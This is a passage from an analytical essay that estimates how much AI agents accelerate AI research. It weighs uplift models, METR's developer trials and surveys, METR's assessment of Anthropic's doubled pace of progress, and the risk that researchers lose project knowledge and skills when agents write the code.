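The uplift in the last column barely changes because the eightfold rise in code output links the other two columns. If code and other work are poor substitutes, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. That leaves most of the week for other work. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend more time on coding, so a modest gain in speed is enough to explain the extra code, and the uplift is about the same. Kwa shows that the estimate is least sensitive to σ when code output has risen about 7.4 times (e²), which is close to eight.

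The first row is the strict bottleneck, and it can't fit the data under these assumptions. If each unit of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers with infinitely fast coding would spend all their time on the other work, which used to take half of it. They would get twice as much of that work done, so they would need only twice as much code. Any more code would be useless, and Kwa assumes researchers don't write useless code. He thinks it reasonable that coding has sped up less than 23 times and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which would put σ at 0.5 or above.

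That inference is only as good as the assumption about useless code. Kwa himself lists reasons why the extra code may be worth less than it appears:

- AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. At the middle estimate of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4.
- Researchers may write code that they would never have bothered with by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a project's dependencies and a complete redo of a project's statistics for the sake of one sanity check.
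- Some people may code more because it has become fun.

He also considers a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than important code, and gets an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66. Applying the middle estimate for verbosity lowers this to between 1.84 and 2.08. His overall central estimate is about 2.5.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of the note, agrees that an uplift of two for a single researcher is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's simplest formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

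Rush's discount also weakens the case against a strict bottleneck. With half the time spent on coding, fixed proportions cap the rise in code output at 2 times, which is not far below 2.5. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, a possibility Kwa mentions for another purpose, the cap would be 2.6, and code output could rise 2.5 times even with σ at 0. Researchers would then have to spend only about 4% of their time coding, which Kwa would find implausibly low. A strict bottleneck therefore remains a poor fit, but it is now unlikely rather than impossible, and the answer depends on internal data about how useful the new code is.

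The figure for time spent coding is as doubtful as the count of lines. Kwa sets it at one half and says a more thorough analysis should vary it. In the Cobb–Douglas case, an eightfold rise gives an uplift of exactly 2 if coding took a third of the time and 1.9 if it took 30%. So the conclusion that uplift exceeds 2 is robust to σ but much less robust to changes in this share.

A researcher uplift of 2.83 would make Anthropic's models improve less than 2.83 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the speed of AI research and development is roughly labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour is the serial uplift and compute is the growth in computing for experiments. With no extra computing, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research and development 1.77 times. Greenblatt also attributes about a third of AI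 progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect, so overall progress speeds up only about 1.5 times. He considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too, which give 1.2 and 1.7. His formula sets no upper limit on the speedup because it is another case of σ = 1, but he warns that it might fail once labour or computing has grown by more than about 30 times.

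### Whether human effort grows with the size of the task

All of these calculations hold the human share constant as tasks get bigger. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a reason why it might stay constant. He treats a task as a series of E decisions and calls a decision novel if the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. If a fraction ν of the decisions are novel, the person has to specify about νE of them. Checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work also take time in proportion to E, so

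human effort = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of verifying, correcting and decomposing. A better agent makes fewer errors and needs less checking, so the number in brackets falls. But a task twice as large still needs twice the human effort, until the agent can handle every decision and all four terms vanish. Liang expects nothing in between. In his words, agents go from needing effort in proportion to the task to needing a fixed amount.

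In one of Liang's simulated cases, 30% of the decisions are novel and the person spends 0.84 units of effort per decision, more than half of it on correcting errors. With a far more accurate agent that also catches most of its own mistakes, the person's effort falls to 0.36 units per decision, of which 0.30 is spent specifying the novel decisions. That 0.30 limits the speedup in the same way as the human share of the work in Amdahl's law. Further improvements in accuracy can save only the remaining 0.06, but an agent that already knows the project could save some of the 0.30.

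Liang fitted curves to his simulations and found that effort grew in direct proportion to task size in every case. This confirms little more than that the code matches the equation, since each simulated decision takes the same effort regardless of how many came before it. He concedes that the result is largely built into the assumptions, so the assumptions are what need testing.

Liang assumes that decisions are independent. In the ablation, though, one sentence about the fair baseline settles the same question for every later run, and in a bigger project it might settle it for hundreds. He replies that such instructions reduce human effort by a large but constant factor, or at most let it grow slightly more slowly than the task. He doesn't prove this, and even slightly slower growth can make a big difference for large tasks. If effort grew as E^0.8, a task 100 times as large would need about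 40 times the effort.

The hypothetical ablation, which takes an hour of the researcher's time, suggests a milder limit. If only the 30 minutes of steering and checking grow with the job, the researcher spends 10 minutes per hour of work on a six-hour job and 5.5 minutes on a sixty-hour one. Effort eventually becomes proportional to job size, as Liang's equation requires, but researchers would save a good deal of time per hour of work before that point.

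Another assumption is that someone has to inspect the output. Liang accepts that tests and formal proofs can remove almost all the effort of checking. People still have to specify what they want, however, because an agent can know that an answer is right without knowing whether it is what the person wanted. Specification also takes less effort when a single score expresses the whole aim. Liang puts such work in a separate class, where human effort doesn't grow with the task, and argues that this class is narrower than AI enthusiasts suppose because people often discover their preferences only when they see a result.

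Liang's weakest assumption for a months-long project is that the agent learns nothing during the task. He names continual learning as the most likely way for the model to fail. If the chance that a decision is novel were inversely proportional to the number of decisions made so far, a task of 1,000 decisions would need about 7.5 specifications and one of 10,000 about 9.8. A new colleague is a little like this, asking many questions in the first week and few in the tenth. Liang also concedes that ν shrinks as agents' knowledge grows, so his claim about proportional effort describes agents at one moment.

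Liang extends the model to teams, where people also spend time keeping their work consistent. When agents help each person produce more, everyone else has more to integrate. For a task of 5,000 decisions, he calculates that the best team without AI has 100 people and finishes in 100 units of time. With agents that raise each person's output tenfold, the best team has 18 people and finishes in 55. The task is done only 1.8 times as fast, but it uses about a tenth as much of people's time. A company with enough other worthwhile projects could put the other 82 people on those, so its total output might rise far more than the speed of any one project. The parameters are all invented, but the gap between project speedup and savings in people's time is general to work that people have to coordinate.

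### The dispute over *AI 2027*

Forecasts of very fast AI progress seem to need speedups far beyond any of these ceilings. *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, estimates how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, and divides that time by the speedup expected from AI at each stage. The median speedup is 5 times for a "superhuman coder", 25 for a "superhuman AI researcher", 250 for a superintelligent researcher and 2,000 for superintelligence in general. These speedups fit more than a century of human work into a few years.

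In April 2025 the forum user snewman objected in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that very large speedups are possible only if AI speeds up nearly every part of the work. He imagined AI research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload. If AI is vastly superhuman at 150 of them and better than people at 40 more, but gives no real help with the last 10, those 10 still make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up by a factor of at most 100. He listed data collection, evaluation design and safety testing among the activities that forecasters tend to overlook.

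The forecast had already answered a simpler version of the objection. Suppose carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Amdahl's law then limits the overall speedup to 2x, but an AI that chose much better experiments could still speed up progress by more than that, because each hour spent running them would produce more progress. Snewman accepted that one strength can sometimes make up for a weakness elsewhere, but doubted that this would work for every bottleneck. He also expected AI to become good at choosing experiments well after it became good at running them. In the shadow evaluations of 2026, agents ran hundreds of experiments competently but chose them badly, which fits that order.

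A commenter applied Amdahl's law in reverse, arguing that if people are slow at some crucial part of research, an AI a hundred times better at that part could speed up the whole enormously, even if it were worse than people at everything else. Snewman replied that research doesn't depend on a single serial task. His answer is reasonable, but it also makes his own argument less exact. If research isn't one serial chain, people can avoid some slow steps, reorder others and work on several at once, so the 1% of activities that can't be sped up much doesn't directly imply a 100-fold limit on the overall speedup.

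The most effective reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that a "superhuman AI researcher" must by definition beat the best human researchers at whatever task would otherwise hold things up. Such a system also runs faster than people. If it were no better than a person at the 10 stubborn activities but did them 30 times as fast, the limit on speedup would rise from 100 to 3,000. Commenters in the same discussion accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be a serious limit, but suggested that choosing experiments much better might get around it.

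In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, snewman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law limits progress once a milestone has been reached. He had read "AI researcher" as covering only what people with that job title do. He now doubted how quickly such a system could be built, since a broader definition makes the milestone harder to reach and nobody would have the system's help along the way. He also still found the largest speedups hard to believe when computers, human experts and real-world data stay roughly fixed, though he admitted this was mostly intuition.

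Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. Greenblatt's reply applies to systems that no longer need people, for which the human share is zero by definition. While agents depend on researchers for project context, the researchers' part takes just as long however many copies of the agent there are, even if the agents become 30 times faster. Snewman had asked for a full list of the activities that go into building a model. Epoch AI's classification now comes close to one, and none of the work that Anthropic has rated on its scale had reached full autonomy.

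## What speedups have been measured

Amdahl's law gives a ceiling on the speedup from the human share of the work and the speed of the agents, but both are hard to observe in real research. Researchers have instead measured results at several levels, from the time a programmer needs for one task to the rate at which a company's models improve. The measured speedups mostly get smaller as the focus moves from individual tasks to overall progress. Technical workers who say AI makes them three times as fast estimate that it at most doubles the value of their work. Staff at Anthropic feel twelve times as productive, while the company's models improve about twice as fast as before. The exception is at the level of single tasks, where a careful experiment found that AI made people slower.

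### Timing single tasks

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks from a project they already worked on, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speedup of about 0.84. On average, the developers overestimated AI's effect by 40 percentage points, so they thought it had cut their time by roughly a fifth.

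One explanation METR gave for the slowdown was that the AI tools lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of their own projects, so the developers had to explain it or fix the output. These developers were also experts, who have the least to gain from delegating.

The trial is out of date as a measure of AI tools because the models it used are several generations old. Its finding that people's sense of their speed differed from their measured speed has held up better.

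METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time, a speedup of about 1.2x, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers the whole dataset an unreliable measure of how AI affected these developers' speed.

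The study ran into trouble because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they would not want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand, and AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes but does nothing for the other six. AI saves 30% of the time overall. If the developer submits all ten tasks, the trial will measure that saving on average. If they hold back two of the four that AI speeds up, it will measure 19%, and if they hold back all four, it will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. It also notes that this problem seems to affect a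 minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates can be.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others produced work of different quality with and without AI, for example by writing more tests in one condition than in the other.

Another difficulty is that developers found it hard to report how long a task took when they had worked on something else while the agent was running. This matters more for people who direct several agents. A researcher who directs six agents and finishes six jobs an hour spends 10 minutes on each, but every job takes an hour by the clock. If each job would also have taken an hour by hand, a trial that timed them by the clock would find no speedup.

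METR is considering several new experiment designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade people to work without AI for a while. METR could also set the tasks itself so that developers can't choose them, but the tasks would then probably resemble the self-contained ones in its benchmarks. Assigning each person to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would solve the problem of withheld tasks, but even fewer people might sign up. The Decoder notes that no one has yet compared the same AI researchers working with and without AI, an experiment that METR would find extremely informative but that is hard to organise.

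### Speed and value in workers' own estimates

No clean experiment has measured how much AI helps researchers, so most estimates come from asking them. The most careful survey, which METR ran between February and April 2026, had 349 respondents, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. They estimated how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become.

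Gains in speed and value can differ because people tend to spend time on work that agents make quick. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard for their data, which would have taken a week by hand. The whole week counts towards the speedup, but the dashboard adds little value if the project hardly needed one.

As a rough illustration, suppose a researcher now does in 40 hours what would have taken 120 hours by hand, a speedup of three. If half of those 120 hours represent dashboards and extra plots worth a sixth as much per hour as the old work, the value of the week's output rises by a factor of only 1.75.

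The survey's medians are similar. Respondents put their speedup at 3x and the increase in value at 1.4x to 2x, depending on how METR phrased the question. One version asked how long they would have needed to produce last month's value without AI. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. When METR used the same wording to ask about three dates, the median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, estimated 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027.

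People recalled a 1.3x gain for early 2025, the same months in which METR's trial measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because the trial covered only 16 developers on projects they knew very well. But the trial also found that people overestimate their gains, so the recalled figure may be too high.

METR gives other reasons to doubt the survey's estimates. About 2% of the people it contacted by email replied, and those who answer a survey on AI tools may like them more than most. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. METR also looked at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. In the two cases where it could examine public work, it was confident that the person had overstated the gain.

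Still, METR found the answers broadly consistent with each other and thinks gains as large as the averages are possible, but it suspects that people would give lower numbers if they thought for longer. It recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers as well as the people doing the work.

Anthropic's internal estimates are much higher. According to The Decoder, 130 employees gave a median estimate of 4x in March 2026 for the boost to their output from Claude Mythos Preview, though the company thought the true number was a bit lower. An October estimate of around 12x was double what staff had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

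METR suspects that Anthropic's staff are answering the wrong question when they estimate their speedup. They may be estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI, including tasks they would never have attempted. Measured that way, the estimated speedup has no natural limit. For example, a researcher whose agents produce a thousand plots overnight could count months of work saved, even though nobody would have made those plots without AI.

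In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that by November METR had also rated answers reporting a twelvefold gain in newer polls as very weak evidence, because people gave them in Slack with little effort and because one person's speedup is not the same as a company's.

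The trend in the answers may be more informative than their size. If people exaggerate by the same factor each time, a rise from 4 to 12 in seven months would mean the true gain had tripled. But the respondents and the models changed between polls, and the October figure covers only staff with access to the best model. People could also exaggerate more as agents take on more work that nobody would otherwise have done.

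### From code to released software

Counting output avoids relying on people's opinions, but the result depends on which stage of the process is counted. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and there was no matching increase in downloads.

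The gap is about what one would expect if code is a fairly small part of what goes into a release. In the Cobb–Douglas production function (σ = 1), 2.8 times as much code gives 1.3 times as many releases if code has a weight of about a quarter. The remaining weight would belong to work such as deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it. He and colleagues saw pressure on reviewing at a company where pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

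This weight is a rough figure. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical rise in coding was smaller and the weight of code larger. Every release also counts the same, whether it fixes a typo or rewrites half the program, so software could improve a good deal without more releases. Some of the extra code may not have reached users yet.

Even so, the result bears on Kwa (2026), who inferred a more than twofold uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code by assuming that coding had taken half of researchers' time. If coding is given a weight of a quarter instead, the same rise implies an uplift of about 1.7-fold. Anthropic itself has called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain."

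Releases are still a poor measure of research results. A thousand lines of experiment code that show an idea doesn't work can be worth writing even if they never lead to a release. For a company that develops AI models, the obvious final output is a better model, and most of the data on model improvement is available only to its own staff.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest outsiders have come to measuring a whole laboratory. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length, reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and how efficiently the company used it, headcount, surveys by team, and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and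 Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

The main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. By METR's figure, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. In a year, the company made roughly as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate.

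Anthropic had earlier fitted a line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, eight in all, and found that scores rose about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about one point above it, within the margin of error. With so few models, one exceptional release can look like a change in the trend.

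thezvi argues that Anthropic's unreleased models show it did not simply make one jump with Mythos and then continue at its old pace, as a sceptic could claim from the public models alone. The Indian Express describes three of the unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. The unreleased models also account for most of the difference between METR's figure and the one Anthropic had published in its system cards, the documents on abilities and risks that accompany a new model.

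| Pace compared with the earlier trend | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 |
| About 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main estimate, which includes newer unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate when models from other companies are included |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | METR's results from different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
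| 1.3 to 3 | METR's overall judgment for October 2026, centred on about 2 |

Adding unreleased models makes the estimate more current, but it could also make the trend line too steep. If older models are dated by their release and the newest by the end of their training, three months before they would normally be released, a year's worth of progress would appear to take nine months. That alone would make the pace look 1.33 times as fast. The estimate avoids this error only if it uses the same kind of date for every model.

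The results also depend on the choice of comparison. The drop to 1.4, which Lorica reports, suggests that part of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic or that Anthropic's earlier trend was unusually flat. According to Infobae, METR itself warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been abnormally slow, in which case some of the later rise would be a return to normal.

METR's other main worry is that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Companies can train models most easily on these tasks, so a model's score on the index could rise much faster than the research judgment that agents lacked in the shadow evaluations. METR also notes that the index could understate what is happening if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again.

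The finding went against expectations. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. People who expect a small effect are less likely to read a large one into ambiguous data, but this doesn't fix the problems with the index.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

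A company's models could improve faster for many reasons, such as more computers, more staff or a lucky run of ideas. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but calls that number very uncertain. It also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI it would be 1.2 times what it was before, so AI multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. METR is more confident that AI accounts for a majority of the acceleration than it is about the exact share. If the share is just over half, the factor is about 1.3.

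The attribution relies partly on the same interviews and surveys that METR treats with caution elsewhere. METR says these are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but this is a weak check because staff reports of a twelvefold gain would be consistent with almost any acceleration.

Anthropic staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, not from agents contributing entirely on their own. This fits Anthropic's own ratings, in which Claude "leads" only a minority of the work. METR did see signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

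The measured doubling is for agents working with researchers who choose the work, supply the context and judge the results, so it gives little evidence of how fast a laboratory could go with agents working alone.

### What outsiders have to take on trust

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

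Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other companies move faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would provide a "roadmap". The argument is reasonable, though it also suits Anthropic's interests, as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

thezvi reads the public version as only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make, with stronger evidence behind it. That may be so. But METR itself says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. An outsider therefore has to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

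Some features of the process support that trust. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models and credits to use them. McCandlish says METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. But two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration gathered much of the data, carried out analysis and gave feedback. METR could hardly have done the work without them, and their assumptions may have influenced what it examined.

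METR criticised its host, Anthropic, finding that the public version of the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

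McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress. The analysis would be useful mainly if it included the data behind METR's redacted passages, since more conclusions from the same hidden evidence would add little.

### OpenAI's index

No outside group has published a comparable study of OpenAI. The company's November report gives its own index of model capability, which rises by 16.4 points a year, compared with about 14 for Epoch AI's index of the best models from all companies. On the face of it, OpenAI is improving about 1.17 times as fast as the field.

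That ratio compares a company with the industry, so it is not an acceleration like the 1.9 at Anthropic, which METR found by comparing the company with its own past. OpenAI's models help set the industry's pace. The comparison also assumes that a point means the same thing on both scales.

A ratio near 1 could occur even if AI had a large effect, as long as every leading company sped up by the same amount. The slope of OpenAI's index before its researchers began using agents heavily would be more useful. Agent use at the company grew enormously during 2026, but no corresponding change is visible in the index.

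### A doubled pace with people still directing

By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, researcher uplift would have to be about 3.6 for AI to multiply the overall pace by 1.7 while computing for experiments stays on its old path. That is above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 and far below the 12 that staff report.

If the uplift were 12, the rule would put the pace at about 2.9 times the old rate, close to the top of METR's range. The twelvefold estimate is therefore hard, but not quite impossible, to reconcile with METR's central figure. The pace also lags the uplift, because a model that finishes training in October contains ideas that researchers tested months earlier with weaker agents. If the October uplift is real, much of its effect will appear in models released in 2027.

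METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Because it also saw no strong diminishing returns, it warned that the acceleration could increase. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The limits it names are algorithmic progress, computing for training and experiments, and data. It doesn't list the time researchers need to brief agents and check their work, so the finding offers no direct evidence about whether that time limits progress.

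The doubling isn't enough to determine that limit either. If Amdahl's law applied to the company as a whole, Anthropic could have doubled its pace with people doing 45% of the work and agents doing the rest 11 times as fast as people would. It would then be close to its ceiling of 2.2 times the original pace. But the pace would also have doubled if people did 10% of the work and agents did the rest only 2.25 times as fast, and the ceiling would then be 10 times the original pace.

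If agents became twice as fast again, the pace would rise only from 2 to 2.1 in the first case but would reach 3.3 in the second. Anthropic's estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, followed by METR's 1.9, show no flattening yet, but all three cover overlapping sets of models and fall within METR's margin of error. With a new model every month or two, the index should distinguish 2.1 from 3.3 within about a year if Anthropic keeps publishing the scores of models it hasn't released.

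## Whether researchers keep their knowledge when agents do the work

Anthropic doubled its pace with researchers who probably learned most of what they know before agents wrote most of the code. If they lose that knowledge, or new colleagues never acquire it, people will need longer to brief agents and check the agents' work. The speedup could then shrink even as agents improve.

### How doing the work builds project knowledge

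In the ablation example, the researcher learned several of the important facts by accident. They might have been trying to explain an odd loss curve when they discovered that the zero setting leaves part of the extra term in place. They learned how much runs vary by watching thirty of them. An agent doing the same debugging would have fixed the problem and perhaps mentioned it halfway through a long summary. The code would have been correct, but the researcher might not have learned a fact they needed for the next brief.

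*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes the same mechanism in software development. Developers who write code from scratch, even messy code, build at least a partial mental model of it because the work takes effort, but they can accept generated code without building one.

Some AI researchers raised this concern before agents could do much. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, and two of them said that researchers may need to know the details of an implementation to understand their results and form new hypotheses. One was particularly sceptical that automating implementation would benefit research. This person said that for new work, "writing it out yourself and seeing all the decisions you have to make" is part of doing good research, because those decisions matter when something breaks later.

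The delegation they had in mind came sooner than most of the eight expected. Only two predicted that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions, and another called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, agents at OpenAI were finishing nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. None of the studies discussed here has measured whether researchers who delegate implementation form worse hypotheses. Anthropic's doubled pace suggests that any such harm has so far been smaller than the gains.

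Delegating work to agents could leave researchers with outdated knowledge of a project, weaken their general skills, and prevent newcomers from building either.

### Project knowledge that goes out of date

Suppose 5% of a project changes each month, and the researcher understands 90% of the changes because they made most of them. They will continue to understand about 90% of the project. If agents raise the rate of change to 15% a month and the researcher understands only 60% of the changes, they will understand about 71% of the project after six months and 60% in the long run. If they understood 60% of the changes but the project still changed by 5% a month, they would understand 82% of it after six months. The share of changes they understand determines the level their knowledge settles at, and the rate of change determines how soon it gets there. These numbers are invented, but they suggest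 that the loss takes months rather than years.

Two experiments in 2026 tested how well people understand code that AI wrote for them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) studied 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in all three methods and, without having warned the participants, asked them to find the errors.

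| Code | Planted errors found | Typical time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with the assistant | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

The assistant cut the average programming time from almost 25 minutes to 14.5, while checking the resulting code took only 30 seconds longer. A developer would have to return to the code about twenty times before the slower checks cancelled the time saved. The missed errors are a bigger worry. Ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self."

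Participants in that experiment still had to copy the assistant's code into place and fix it. Coding agents take over those steps too, and the loss of understanding seems to be larger. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. About half had an agent that edited their code directly, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code. Agent users who approved changes file by file understood more than those who accepted everything automatically, but still less than the average chatbot user.

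All the students then had to extend their game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, because the agent users started with better code but understood it less. That is a fairly mild penalty, and Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

These experiments used small programs and tested people soon after they finished coding. Project context is also more than knowing what a function does. It includes, for example, why the team stopped trusting a data mix. A company could run a better test by planting errors in agents' results and recording, over several months, how many the researchers catch.

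Oertel and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of the extra time needed for the ablation, which takes an hour of the researcher's time, including 20 minutes of checking. If the researcher knows the surrounding code only as well as participants knew code written with the assistant, checking takes about 26 minutes. If the code is as unfamiliar as the third method, checking takes 54 minutes and the whole job takes 94 minutes of the researcher's time. The speedup on each ablation then falls from a factor of six to just under four. For the researcher who runs four ablations a week and spends 16 hours on other work, uplift falls from 2 to 1.8.

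Missed errors could take more time than slower checking. In the earlier example, 65% of delegated jobs fail, and one failure in twenty goes unnoticed and takes 40 hours to undo. That averages two hours per failed job, or 78 minutes per delegated job. If the share of failures that go unnoticed rises in the same proportion as missed errors did between handwritten and assisted code (from 11.5% to 20%), the average rises to about 136 minutes. This adds 58 minutes per delegated job, compared with six minutes for the slower check.

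A gap in one researcher's knowledge may not matter if a colleague can fill it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a review of 76 blog posts, articles and other sources by software practitioners. It defines cognitive debt as the gap between how well a person or team understands software and how well they need to understand it for their work. In this account, the problem starts when nobody on the team covers the gap. The practitioners recommend smaller changes, written reasons for design decisions and a check that someone understands the code before it is merged. These sources show what developers worry about, but not how common the problem is.

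Some developers have stopped trying to understand all of their code. One developer in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described giving an AI the bugs in code that people can't understand, then running tests to see whether its fix had broken anything. This works when the tests are good. But a team can't use this method to check whether an ablation used the fair baseline unless someone who knows about the baseline writes the test.

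### Skills that weaken without practice

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents reported using Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of it. Some worried that their skills were fading. One explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant, but that this reading builds a picture of how the system works. Claude now often takes them straight to the problem.

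People need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may weaken those skills, a problem Anthropic called the "paradox of supervision". Some engineers occasionally solved a problem without Claude to stay in practice. Others were not worried, and one admitted to losing skills but expected to recover them if needed.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest because the most capable model it covered was Claude Opus 4. It also recorded people's fears and did not measure how well they could code. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond. But one answer helps explain why the risk may have grown since. An engineer described a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacked so much of their knowledge of the team's code that it was easier to do the job themselves. Coding by hand also kept the engineer's knowledge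 current. As agents get better at finding context in the code, researchers will have fewer reasons to do such jobs themselves.

An experiment with logic puzzles gives more direct evidence that relying on AI can hold skills back. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. People who put more independent effort into the puzzles improved more. But a person solving unfamiliar puzzles is still learning, and a researcher with ten years of experience may lose skill much more slowly.

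Researchers also still get some practice, since 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed a person's help or failed. Engineers surveyed twice, six months apart, for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) felt that their work was shifting from writing code to verifying it, so they may be getting better at spotting mistakes.

Researchers' weakening skills are unlikely to reduce the speedup from agents much in the next year or two. The risk grows as agents improve, because people will practise less and the remaining failures will probably be the hardest to diagnose. But fewer tasks will then need human skill, so the overall effect on speed could be positive or negative.

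### Newcomers who never build the knowledge

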